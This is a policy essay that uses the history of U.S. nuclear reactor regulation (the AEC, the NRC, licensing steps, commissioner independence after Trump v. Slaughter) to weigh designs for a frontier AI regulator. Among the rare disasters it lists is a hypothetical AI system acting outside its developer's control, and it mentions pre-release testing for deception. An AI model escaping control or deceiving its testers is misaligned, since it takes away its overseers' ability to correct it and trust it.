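# Nuclear safety regulation in the United States as a precedent for regulating frontier AI

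## How the United States came to regulate nuclear safety

Since 1954, federal law has required a license to build or run a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. Congress first charged the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with enforcing this rule, though the AEC also made nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power. A separate safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has enforced it since January 1975. People who want a safety regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, sometimes point to this history. It appeals to them partly because Congress required licenses for commercial reactors before anyone had built one.

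### How a power reactor works

A nuclear plant makes electricity much as a coal plant does, by boiling water and sending the steam through a turbine. The heat comes from fission. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Operators keep this chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons. The uranium sits in thin metal tubes, bundled into a core inside a thick steel pressure vessel. In American power plants, ordinary water runs through the core and carries the heat away.

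Inserting the control rods stops a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the core keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and continue to decay. Engineers call this decay heat. A large existing reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). Just after shutdown, a few percent of that remains, on the order of a hundred megawatts, and it fades slowly. Water therefore has to keep moving through the core long after the plant has stopped making electricity.

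Without that water the core can melt. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's official history, describes the sequence that most worried reactor experts in the 1960s. A large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The emergency core cooling system, backup equipment that should flood the core, also fails. Decay heat then melts the fuel, which may burn through the pressure vessel. A meltdown endangers the public only if radioactive material escapes the plant, and the last barrier against that is the containment building, a massive reinforced concrete shell around the reactor and its steam equipment.

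Experts trusted the containment buildings of small reactors to hold even in the worst case. As reactors grew, their larger cores produced more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967, a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported to the AEC that a core meltdown was improbable but could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor or set off a steam or chemical explosion. From then on, protecting the public meant preventing a meltdown, which depended on the emergency cooling systems. Walker and Wellock note that the AEC had very little experience testing these systems.

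### From government monopoly to licensed industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five commissioners, and made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly. The act stressed weapons and secrecy and did not allow for private commercial use.

Congress reversed its policy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened technical data to companies and let them build and run reactors under license, with one approval to start construction and another to begin operating. Forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear plants to supply electricity. According to Walker and Wellock, officials acted mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. One AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, was already speaking of a "nuclear power race" in 1953. The Act also required the AEC both to encourage the industry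 and to protect the public from it, and the conflict between these roles eventually led the agency to lose its credibility.

Utilities were slow to build nuclear plants at first because they cost more than coal plants and offered no quick profit. By August 1955, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build one. Orders rose sharply after 1963, when General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to open up the market. Westinghouse responded with similar offers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49 percent of the generating capacity they bought.

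These reactors were also much bigger. The industry had experience operating units of about 200 megawatts of electricity or less, and it was now selling units of 800 and 1,000. The AEC could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600 percent. By Walker and Wellock's figures, the average construction permit review went from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, reports a steeper increase, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. The two sets of figures may measure different things, but both show reviews getting longer.

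By the early 1970s, utilities were complaining that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took too long to license plants, while other critics said it was too lax about safety. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing, and presumably license faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the AEC into one agency to develop energy technology and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to regulate nuclear safety.

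The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. That March, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. In October the agency published the Reactor Safety Study, which it describes as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. This kind of assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, the NRC turned its attention from licensing new plants to overseeing the ones already running.

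Plant owners objected to that scrutiny through the 1980s and 1990s, complaining that inspectors overwhelmed them with minor requirements. Congress's auditors, however, complained in 1997 that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. In response, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, under which it grades each problem at a plant by its importance to safety and takes stronger action on more serious ones. Longstreth and colleagues report that both the industry and a prominent former critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the change.

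The latest reforms have focused on new reactors. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in 2019, required the NRC to write licensing rules that did not assume a water-cooled design. These rules, known as Part 53, took effect in April 2026. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to rewrite its mission statement, which since January 2025 has included "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and for deadlines on its licensing decisions. Three weeks later he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) describes this as the first such dismissal in the agency's history.

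The NRC was still turning that order into rules in the autumn of 2026. Its final rule *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets companies seeking a commercial license draw on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). Another final rule sets deadlines for contested licensing hearings announced on or after December 3, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A third would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review reactor safety. That rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

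### The NRC today

The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, which generate about 20 percent of the country's electricity. The two newest, both in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. The NRC also oversees research reactors, fuel factories, nuclear waste and the radioactive materials that hospitals and factories use, so only part of its staff works on power plants.

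The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* gives the agency's size on paper:

| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $971 million | $892 million |
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 2,802 | 2,606 |
| Of these, for operating reactors | 1,380 | 1,276 |
| Budget recovered from fees | $819 million | $756 million |

The 2026 figures amount to roughly 15 staff per licensed power reactor, excluding lawyers, computer support and other overhead. Fees from applicants and license holders cover about 84 percent of the budget.

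Actual staffing is lower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 projects about 2,450 full-time equivalents for the fiscal year. In the first nine months of that year, 357 people left and 72 joined. According to Geiger, many of the agency's most senior technical experts left in 2025.

Up to five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The President nominates them for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and picks one as chairman. The commission writes binding safety rules, issues licenses, inspects plants and takes enforcement action. To get a license, an applicant must show, with detailed analysis and test data, that the design gives "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. The National Academies explain that the NRC can also order changes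 to an existing reactor if they are needed for adequate protection or if their benefits justify the cost. *Nuclear regulatory policy* (Greenberg, 2024) highlights the NRC's power to shut down a facility for serious safety violations.

### The problem that reactors and frontier AI share

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior comes from billions of numerical settings that a computer adjusts during training. Its developer trains it first on huge quantities of text, code and images, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same model can write software, answer a medical question or help plan an experiment. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training, because they don't design its abilities part by part, as engineers design a cooling system.

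The accidents that matter most for reactor safety are rare and very large, so experience is a poor guide. If a single reactor had a severe accident on average once in 10,000 years of operation, a fleet of 94 would have one about every 106 years. A regulator who saw thirty years without one could hardly tell whether the true rate was that or three times higher. The AEC's Clifford Beck conceded the point to Congress in 1967, saying that nobody expected a large release of radioactivity but no one could say "with full certainty" that it would not occur. Fears about frontier AI also concern rare, very large disasters, including a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a crippling cyberattack, and a system that acts outside its developer's control. There is much less agreement on how such a disaster would unfold than there was on what would follow a burst pipe in a reactor.

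The NRC also relies on the companies it regulates for much of its information. A reactor company may pay the NRC tens of millions of dollars in review fees, and the National Academies estimate that it spends many hundreds of millions on the tests, analyses and documents behind its application. The company does most of this work, and the NRC checks it. The AEC began with its own laboratories and experimental reactors, whereas in frontier AI the companies hold the models and training records and employ a large share of the people who understand them.

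The government also wants the technology to succeed. In 1955 AEC Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In his 2025 order, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". The government's wish to lead the world in AI creates the same pressure, with China as the rival instead of the Soviet Union. This pressure does not always work against safety, since AEC officials understood that one bad accident could set the industry back by years. But it leaves a regulator worried about regulating both too much and too little, while the industry will usually notice only when it regulates too much.

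Anyone setting up a safety regulator under these conditions has to make a series of decisions, in roughly this order:

1. Who regulates, and how independent is the regulator of the industry and of the President?
2. Which activities need a license, and at what stage?
3. How safe is safe enough, and what must a company do to prove it?
4. Who inspects, and who can order operations to stop?
5. How does everyone learn from accidents and near misses?
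6. How much inspection can the industry do for itself?
7. Who pays when something goes wrong?

The United States has spent decades answering each of these questions for reactors, and people have long argued over whether the safety was worth the cost. Whether any of those answers suits AI depends on how much an AI model resembles a nuclear power plant.

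## Who regulates, and how independent the regulator is

Setting up a regulator means choosing which body makes the rules, who can overrule it and who pays for it. Congress made these choices twice for reactors, first with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and then with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose members the President could not freely dismiss. President Trump has gained far more control over the NRC since 2025, so people who want an NRC for AI need to explain whether they mean the commission before or after that change.

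### Promotion and safety inside the AEC

The AEC's two jobs came into conflict early. In 1956 a company wanted to build Fermi 1, a new kind of reactor cooled by liquid sodium, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the AEC's chairman told Congress he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency had not finished its review. The AEC then granted the construction permit. After the reactor reached full power, a fault in the sodium circulation melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and the accident did not seriously test the plant's other layers of protection.

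The AEC also withheld unfavorable safety research. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update a 1957 study of the worst accident a power reactor could have. The researchers found that an accident at one of the new, larger plants could do considerably more harm than the earlier study had estimated. The AEC described this finding to Congress in general terms in 1965 but did not publish the work, and the public saw the drafts only in 1973. An agency responsible only for safety would have had little reason to withhold them, but the AEC was also trying to build up the nuclear industry, and utilities were just starting to order large plants.

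The AEC's regulatory staff also depended on the agency's promotional side for research. The Division of Reactor Development and Technology controlled the money for safety experiments, and its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The regulators and the ACRS wanted more tests of how ordinary water-cooled plants would behave in an accident, but they could only request them. When critics challenged the emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, the AEC lacked much of the evidence it needed to answer them. In 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned.

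### What the 1974 Act separated

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's laboratories, weapons work and reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC got licensing, inspection and its own office of safety research. Congress also tried to protect the NRC from the White House. No more than three of the five commissioners can belong to one party, and under the Act the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

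After the split, the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC and kept their habits. Longstreth and colleagues describe an agency that still tried to regulate "power plants not people" and was careful not to take over the owner's responsibility for safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission, which included both supporters and opponents of nuclear power, criticized the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top."

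This could happen without anyone at the NRC deliberately favoring the industry. Licensing had been the agency's main work since it opened, so managers probably measured success by how many reviews they finished. The same could happen at an AI regulator whose staff came from AI companies or from a government office set up to help them.

### Five commissioners or one administrator

The Kemeny Commission also thought that the NRC had too many people at the top. It found the role of the five commissioners unclear, and concluded that the commissioners were unsure of it themselves. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator from outside the agency. This person would serve a long term that did not coincide with the President's, but the President could remove the administrator at any time.

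Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chairman. Under his 1980 reorganization plan, the chairman runs the staff, speaks for the agency and can act alone for the commission in an emergency. The five members still vote on policy, rules and formal orders. The plan fixed part of the problem Kemeny's group had found, because five people cannot jointly manage an emergency or a staff of thousands.

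An agency with a single head can act faster, and it is clear who is responsible. Alexander Hamilton made this argument for a single President, warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." Members of a commission have to persuade one another, and those who lose a vote can explain their disagreement publicly. Staggered terms also make it harder for a new President to change everything at once.

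The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a rough comparison because it has a single administrator who answers to the President. Longstreth and colleagues observe that agencies such as the EPA operate very differently depending on which party holds the White House, while the NRC has been steadier. They attribute this to broad support for nuclear power from both parties, so the NRC's structure may be only part of the reason. Steadiness is especially important in this industry because a plant can take a decade to build, and the company needs consistent rules throughout.

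### A second opinion

In 1957, after the dispute over the Fermi reactor, Congress wrote the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) into law and required it to publish its reports on license applications. Its members are part-time experts who cannot block a license, but they can force the agency to answer a technical objection in public, which the AEC was not required to do in 1956.

The ACRS reviews every application for a new reactor, including reactors much like those already running. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that supports advanced reactors, interviewed regulators and current and former committee members. It concluded that the committee's reviews of familiar water-cooled designs took too long and were generally not useful, but that its reviews of new designs were valuable. Longstreth and colleagues cite these findings in arguing that the committee should concentrate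 on new and high-risk questions, such as how far emergency planning should extend around an advanced reactor.

The NRC's new rule on the committee goes further than that. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew a license. The committee will stop reviewing emergency planning beyond the site, and it will no longer review the agency's safety research every three years. It will also lose the power to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. The NRC can still ask for a particular study, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has supported the rule. But outside experts are most useful when they can raise questions the agency would rather avoid, and they will have fewer ways to do so. By the NRC's higher estimate, the change will save about $390,000 a year, which is very little for an agency with a budget of nearly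 a billion dollars.

An equivalent committee for AI would face more new questions than the ACRS, because companies release new models every few months. It would also be harder to staff, because people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a company's safety tests often work for an AI company or own shares in one.

### Who pays

Fees cover most of the NRC's budget. Congress allowed agencies to charge for their services in 1952. In 1990, with the federal deficit growing, it ordered the NRC to recover at least 90 percent of its budget through fees, though later laws have exempted some activities. The NRC charges by the hour for work on each application and collects the rest through annual fees from license holders.

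The fees that companies pay to fund the NRC give them little control over it, although the arrangement may look likely to cause regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The fees are compulsory, Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and a utility that dislikes an inspection cannot take its fees to another regulator. Senator Domenici's 1998 threat to cut the agency's budget worked because the NRC still needed Congress to approve its spending.

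The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more, and companies suspect the agency of prolonging reviews. The fees are also a heavier burden for a start-up with one design than for a large utility. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress required lower fees for developers of advanced reactors until 2030, and for fiscal 2025 the NRC set their rate at $148 an hour, less than half its usual charge. Longstreth and colleagues would go further and fund the agency mainly from general taxes, though they concede that fees discourage frivolous or premature applications. The large AI companies could easily afford such fees, but a small developer might not be able to unless Congress set them by company size.

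### How the President gained control

President Trump changed the NRC's relationship with the White House in several steps. Executive Order 14215, from early 2025, required independent agencies to submit regulations to a White House office for review before proposing or issuing them, as other agencies already did. The NRC used to publish draft rules early, collect comments and revise them before making a formal proposal. Longstreth and colleagues report that it can no longer do so, and that the public now gets just 30 days to comment after a proposal appears. This also hurts plant owners, who often knew best which parts of a draft would not work.

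Executive Order 14300 set out what Trump wanted the NRC to do. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gives the full text. It sets a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and orders the NRC to:

- weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when it makes licensing decisions;
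- reorganize and cut staff, in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, though licensing of new reactors may grow;
- decide on new reactors within 18 months and on continued operation of existing ones within a year, with caps on the fees it can collect if it takes longer;
- reconsider its radiation limits, including the assumption that any dose may do some harm;
- speed up approval of designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already tested;
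- finish the wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months.

The scale of the NRC's revisions is unusual. According to a September 18 letter to its chairman, Ho Nieh, the NRC has 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The signers support efficient regulation but doubt that the NRC has worked out the combined effect of so many changes, and they asked for the technical or legal reason behind each one. A regulator that has to rewrite nearly everything by a fixed date while losing staff will struggle to notice when two changes, each reasonable on its own, remove the same protection.

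The order also brings promotion and regulation closer together again. The Department of Energy helps companies develop the same reactors whose test data the NRC will now accept. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that companies could avoid independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it has delegated none of its decisions and that applicants must meet the same safety requirements as before. Using another agency's test data is sensible if the NRC's engineers have the time and standing to reject it, which the AEC's regulators often lacked.

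President Trump then dismissed Commissioner Hanson in June 2025. Trump had nominated Hanson in 2020, President Biden had made him chairman, and his term ran until 2029. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025), Hanson said that the President had given no cause. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." Some people who wanted more reactors objected. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for the field, warned that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power.

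Hanson's removal appeared to break the 1974 Act, but a year later the Supreme Court struck down a nearly identical protection at another agency in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could not stop the President from firing the agency's commissioners at will. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent commissions had relied.

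Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, so officials who use that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them. The FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The NRC also writes binding rules and enforces them. *Slaughter* did not rule on the NRC, but the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists it among the agencies whose protection from removal is now in doubt.

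The Court left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve. Lawyers disagree about how much it settled in *Trump v. Cook*, a ruling on a Federal Reserve governor issued the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) takes *Cook* to uphold the governors' protection. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case, and the National Law Review considers the constitutional question open. Under any of these readings, an AI agency would probably be unable to use the exception, because the exception depends on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to national banks from the country's first decades.

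Congress still has other tools. It can require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a President's choices. These tools make it harder for a President to push through a change, but they can also stop an agency from doing anything. Voting rules also need careful wording, because a President who fires two of five commissioners blocks the agency if decisions require four votes, but takes it over if they require four-fifths of the remaining members.

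The NRC's leaders say the agency still makes its own decisions. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Nieh defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity required regulators to license reactors faster. He may be right about his own commission, but he and his colleagues now have good reason to think the President can dismiss them for a decision he dislikes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that has influenced a vote.

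### The case against an independent NRC

Supporters of these changes argue that independence had left the NRC answerable to nobody. Trump's order points out that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels. A regulator left alone will tend to be too cautious, because people notice when a plant it approved fails but rarely notice when a plant is never built.

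Plant owners have their own evidence that the NRC's power is unchecked. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the agency. The firm found that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution for refusing an NRC request. The industry paid for this study, but the NRC's inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the more important safety issues.

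There is also a democratic argument against independence, since voters can remove a President but not a commissioner. Roberts added in *Slaughter* that agencies free of the President often end up more obedient to Congress. The NRC's history partly supports him, because the NRC changed its oversight of plants in response to Domenici's threat.

That same history weakens the case for letting the President fire commissioners. Congress had already shown it could correct the NRC, through that threat and new laws in 2019 and 2024. The NRC has since become faster, finishing its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But Congress had been pressing for faster reviews for years, so the improvement is hard to credit to Hanson's removal.

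The reactor counts in the order don't show that regulation stopped construction either. Many plants permitted before 1978 opened in the 1980s. Longstreth and colleagues note that orders had slowed before Three Mile Island, and that cheap natural gas, a recession and the Fukushima accident in Japan ended a later revival. The NRC probably did make nuclear power slower and more expensive to build, but new plants would still have had to compete with cheap natural gas under a less independent commission.

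Independence also has some value for the industry. Longstreth and colleagues argue that the NRC's reputation for independence helps American companies sell reactors abroad. A foreign buyer gains little from an NRC license if the President can order the NRC to issue it.

### An NRC for AI

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes an agency close to the original NRC. It would have five members, including a chair, and could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license companies and whether the companies should pay for it. Representative Ro Khanna has also called for a commission similar to the NRC.

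A commission created by Congress is the option with the clearest legal force. It could compel a company to hand over information, its members would have to explain their decisions publicly, and courts could check whether it had acted within the law. Its weakness is that Congress can no longer guarantee the independence from the President that made the original design attractive. Sunstein favors independence in principle, but he thinks it unlikely that Congress has the power to grant it after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the President could publicly promise not to remove members without cause. No court would enforce that promise, though breaking it might hurt a President politically.

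If the President can remove commissioners at will, a commission is closer to the single administrator Kemeny proposed, whom the President could also have removed at will. Congress would then be choosing mainly between the speed of one administrator and the open disagreement of a commission. Carter's compromise might suit AI fairly well, because a chair could act alone when a model is causing harm, while rules that apply to every company would still need a vote.

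### A regulator that the industry pays for

Another approach would leave much of the work to a body outside the government, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier AI models before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. Hassabis wants a board of independent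 technical experts, with the industry paying for the staff and computing power.

The Trump administration was considering a similar plan that month. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump had not yet reviewed it. The companies wanted more predictable oversight. In June the government had placed export controls on Anthropic's best models, which led the company to disable them temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. AI companies, like utilities, can benefit from a regulator with settled rules.

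A FINRA-style body could hire quickly and pay salaries closer to the industry's, which matters when most of the expertise is inside a few companies. A government agency can struggle to replace experts who leave. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior experts who had left the agency.

Industry funding can compromise a regulator's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the public members can develop industry ties of their own. NRC fees pose less of a risk because Congress controls the agency's budget. An AI regulator could have a similar safeguard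 if its fees were compulsory and someone outside the industry set the total. The Council on Foreign Relations also proposes spending company money on shared testing equipment and keeping it away from whoever decides what counts as safe.

Being private would not protect such a body from White House influence either. It would get its authority from the SEC, which Sotomayor lists among the agencies at risk after *Slaughter*. A President who could replace the SEC's commissioners could change what they required of the AI body.

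### The office that already exists

The Department of Commerce already has an office that works on AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Building on it would be the quickest choice, since a new commission would need a law, a budget and confirmed members before it could test anything. A government office can also handle secrets more easily than a private body, which matters because a test showing how a model could help attack a power grid would be worth stealing. Bills now in Congress would create a regulator within Commerce.

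CAISSI is far from being an independent regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, outside testers see models only when a company agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A company can therefore withhold what it does not want examined. The AEC had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has a similar conflict because a large part of its job is to help American business succeed, and the center's own name includes innovation.

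CAISSI's independence is already in question. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Executive Order 14215 at least put White House control of the NRC's rules in writing, where Congress and the courts could examine it. But if a White House official informally asks CAISSI to soften a test result, there may be no order to challenge.

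## What needs a license, and when

Congress also has to decide which activities need the regulator's permission, and when. For reactors, it required permission twice, before construction and before operation. Companies could start building while they finished the design, but the AEC made its main safety decision after they had spent most of the money. An AI regulator that decides only at release would have the same problem, because the company would already have paid to train the model.

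### How a company gets a reactor license

Almost every American power reactor got its license under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) names only two exceptions, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Part 50 works in six steps:

1. The company applies for a construction permit. Its application covers the site closely but describes the reactor only in general terms.
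2. The NRC's staff check the company's analysis, send it questions, and write up their findings on safety and the environment.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews the application and publishes a report.
4. The NRC holds a public hearing, where opponents can challenge the staff's findings.
5. The NRC grants or refuses the construction permit.
6. During construction, the company finishes the design and applies for an operating license. The staff and the ACRS review the plant again, and opponents can ask for another hearing. The company cannot load fuel until the NRC grants this license.

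The last approval sensibly comes before the company loads the fuel, because a reactor cannot melt down until it has fuel and the chain reaction starts. Until then, a company that builds a bad reactor risks only its own money.

NRC staff can stop an application without formally finding the reactor unsafe. Oklo, a start-up, applied to build a very small reactor and used its own method to show that the reactor was safe. The NRC ended the review in 2022 because Oklo had not answered its questions adequately, though the company could apply again. Applicants have to show that their reactors are safe, so missing evidence counts against them.

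If opponents contest an application, a panel of administrative judges called the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the dispute. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The law requires a hearing on each construction permit even when nobody objects. Longstreth and colleagues would abolish that requirement.

### Fermi 1 and the trouble with deciding late

A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit that became the legal test of this two-step procedure. In November 1955 a small experimental reactor of the same general kind had partly melted in Idaho, and nobody yet fully understood why. The ACRS worried that melted fuel in the much larger Detroit plant might collect in a shape that restarted the chain reaction violently. Experiments might settle the question, but the committee could not promise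 they would do so in time.

The AEC issued the construction permit anyway in August 1956. It reasoned that the company could resolve the open questions during construction, and that the AEC could still refuse an operating license. Three labor unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit, arguing that the AEC had to find the reactor safe before anyone built it so close to a large city. A federal appeals court agreed in 1960.

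The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961, by seven votes to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers*. Justice William Brennan wrote that at first the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that the company could build and run such a reactor safely at that site. The AEC could leave the full safety finding until the operating license. The company was building at its own risk, and the Court would not assume that the AEC would let the money already spent affect its judgment.

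Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought it would. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant."

Fermi 1 started up in 1963 and spent several years in low-power tests. In October 1966, some of its fuel melted because a loose piece of metal inside the vessel had blocked the flow of sodium. The owners repaired the reactor, ran it again from 1970, and closed it permanently in 1972. The accident did not prove the ACRS right, since the melted fuel did not restart the chain reaction. But the AEC had approved construction without knowing whether that could happen, and so risked finding out from an accident.

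Douglas's worry applies well beyond Fermi 1. A regulator that refuses to license a finished plant wastes the owner's investment and may leave a region short of electricity. It also has to explain why it allowed construction. It will be tempted to require another repair or condition instead, even if it should deny the license.

Regulators could still refuse a license after a plant was mostly built, but it was difficult. In January 1984 a licensing board denied an operating license to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors. The refusal was useful because it led to further inspections of the work. After those and another hearing, the board approved the plant that October, and it later opened.

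Late decisions can also hurt the company. The owners of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania got an operating license for their first reactor about six years after its construction permit. The second took 13 years. They were still building it when the accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to impose more requirements on every plant. Slow construction caused some of the delay, but a company that builds before the rules are settled may have to rebuild part of its plant.

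### One license or two

In the late 1980s the NRC created a second procedure, Part 52, to settle more questions before construction. A company can apply for one combined license to build and operate a reactor. The license lists the inspections and tests the finished plant must pass and the results that count as passing. If the plant passes, the company can load fuel without another full safety decision.

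Part 52 also lets companies get parts of a project approved early. A utility can have a site approved before choosing a reactor. A manufacturer can have a design certified once and then sell it to many utilities, and the NRC will not review it again at each site unless there is significant new information.

This protects companies from late surprises but requires them to complete much more of the design before they build. Builders often find problems during construction, and changing an approved design can require the NRC's permission. The National Academies report that this was one reason for the long delays at Vogtle, whose two new reactors were the first to use a combined license. They suggest that a manufacturer build the first reactor of a new kind under Part 50, improve the design based on that experience, and then have it certified under Part 52.

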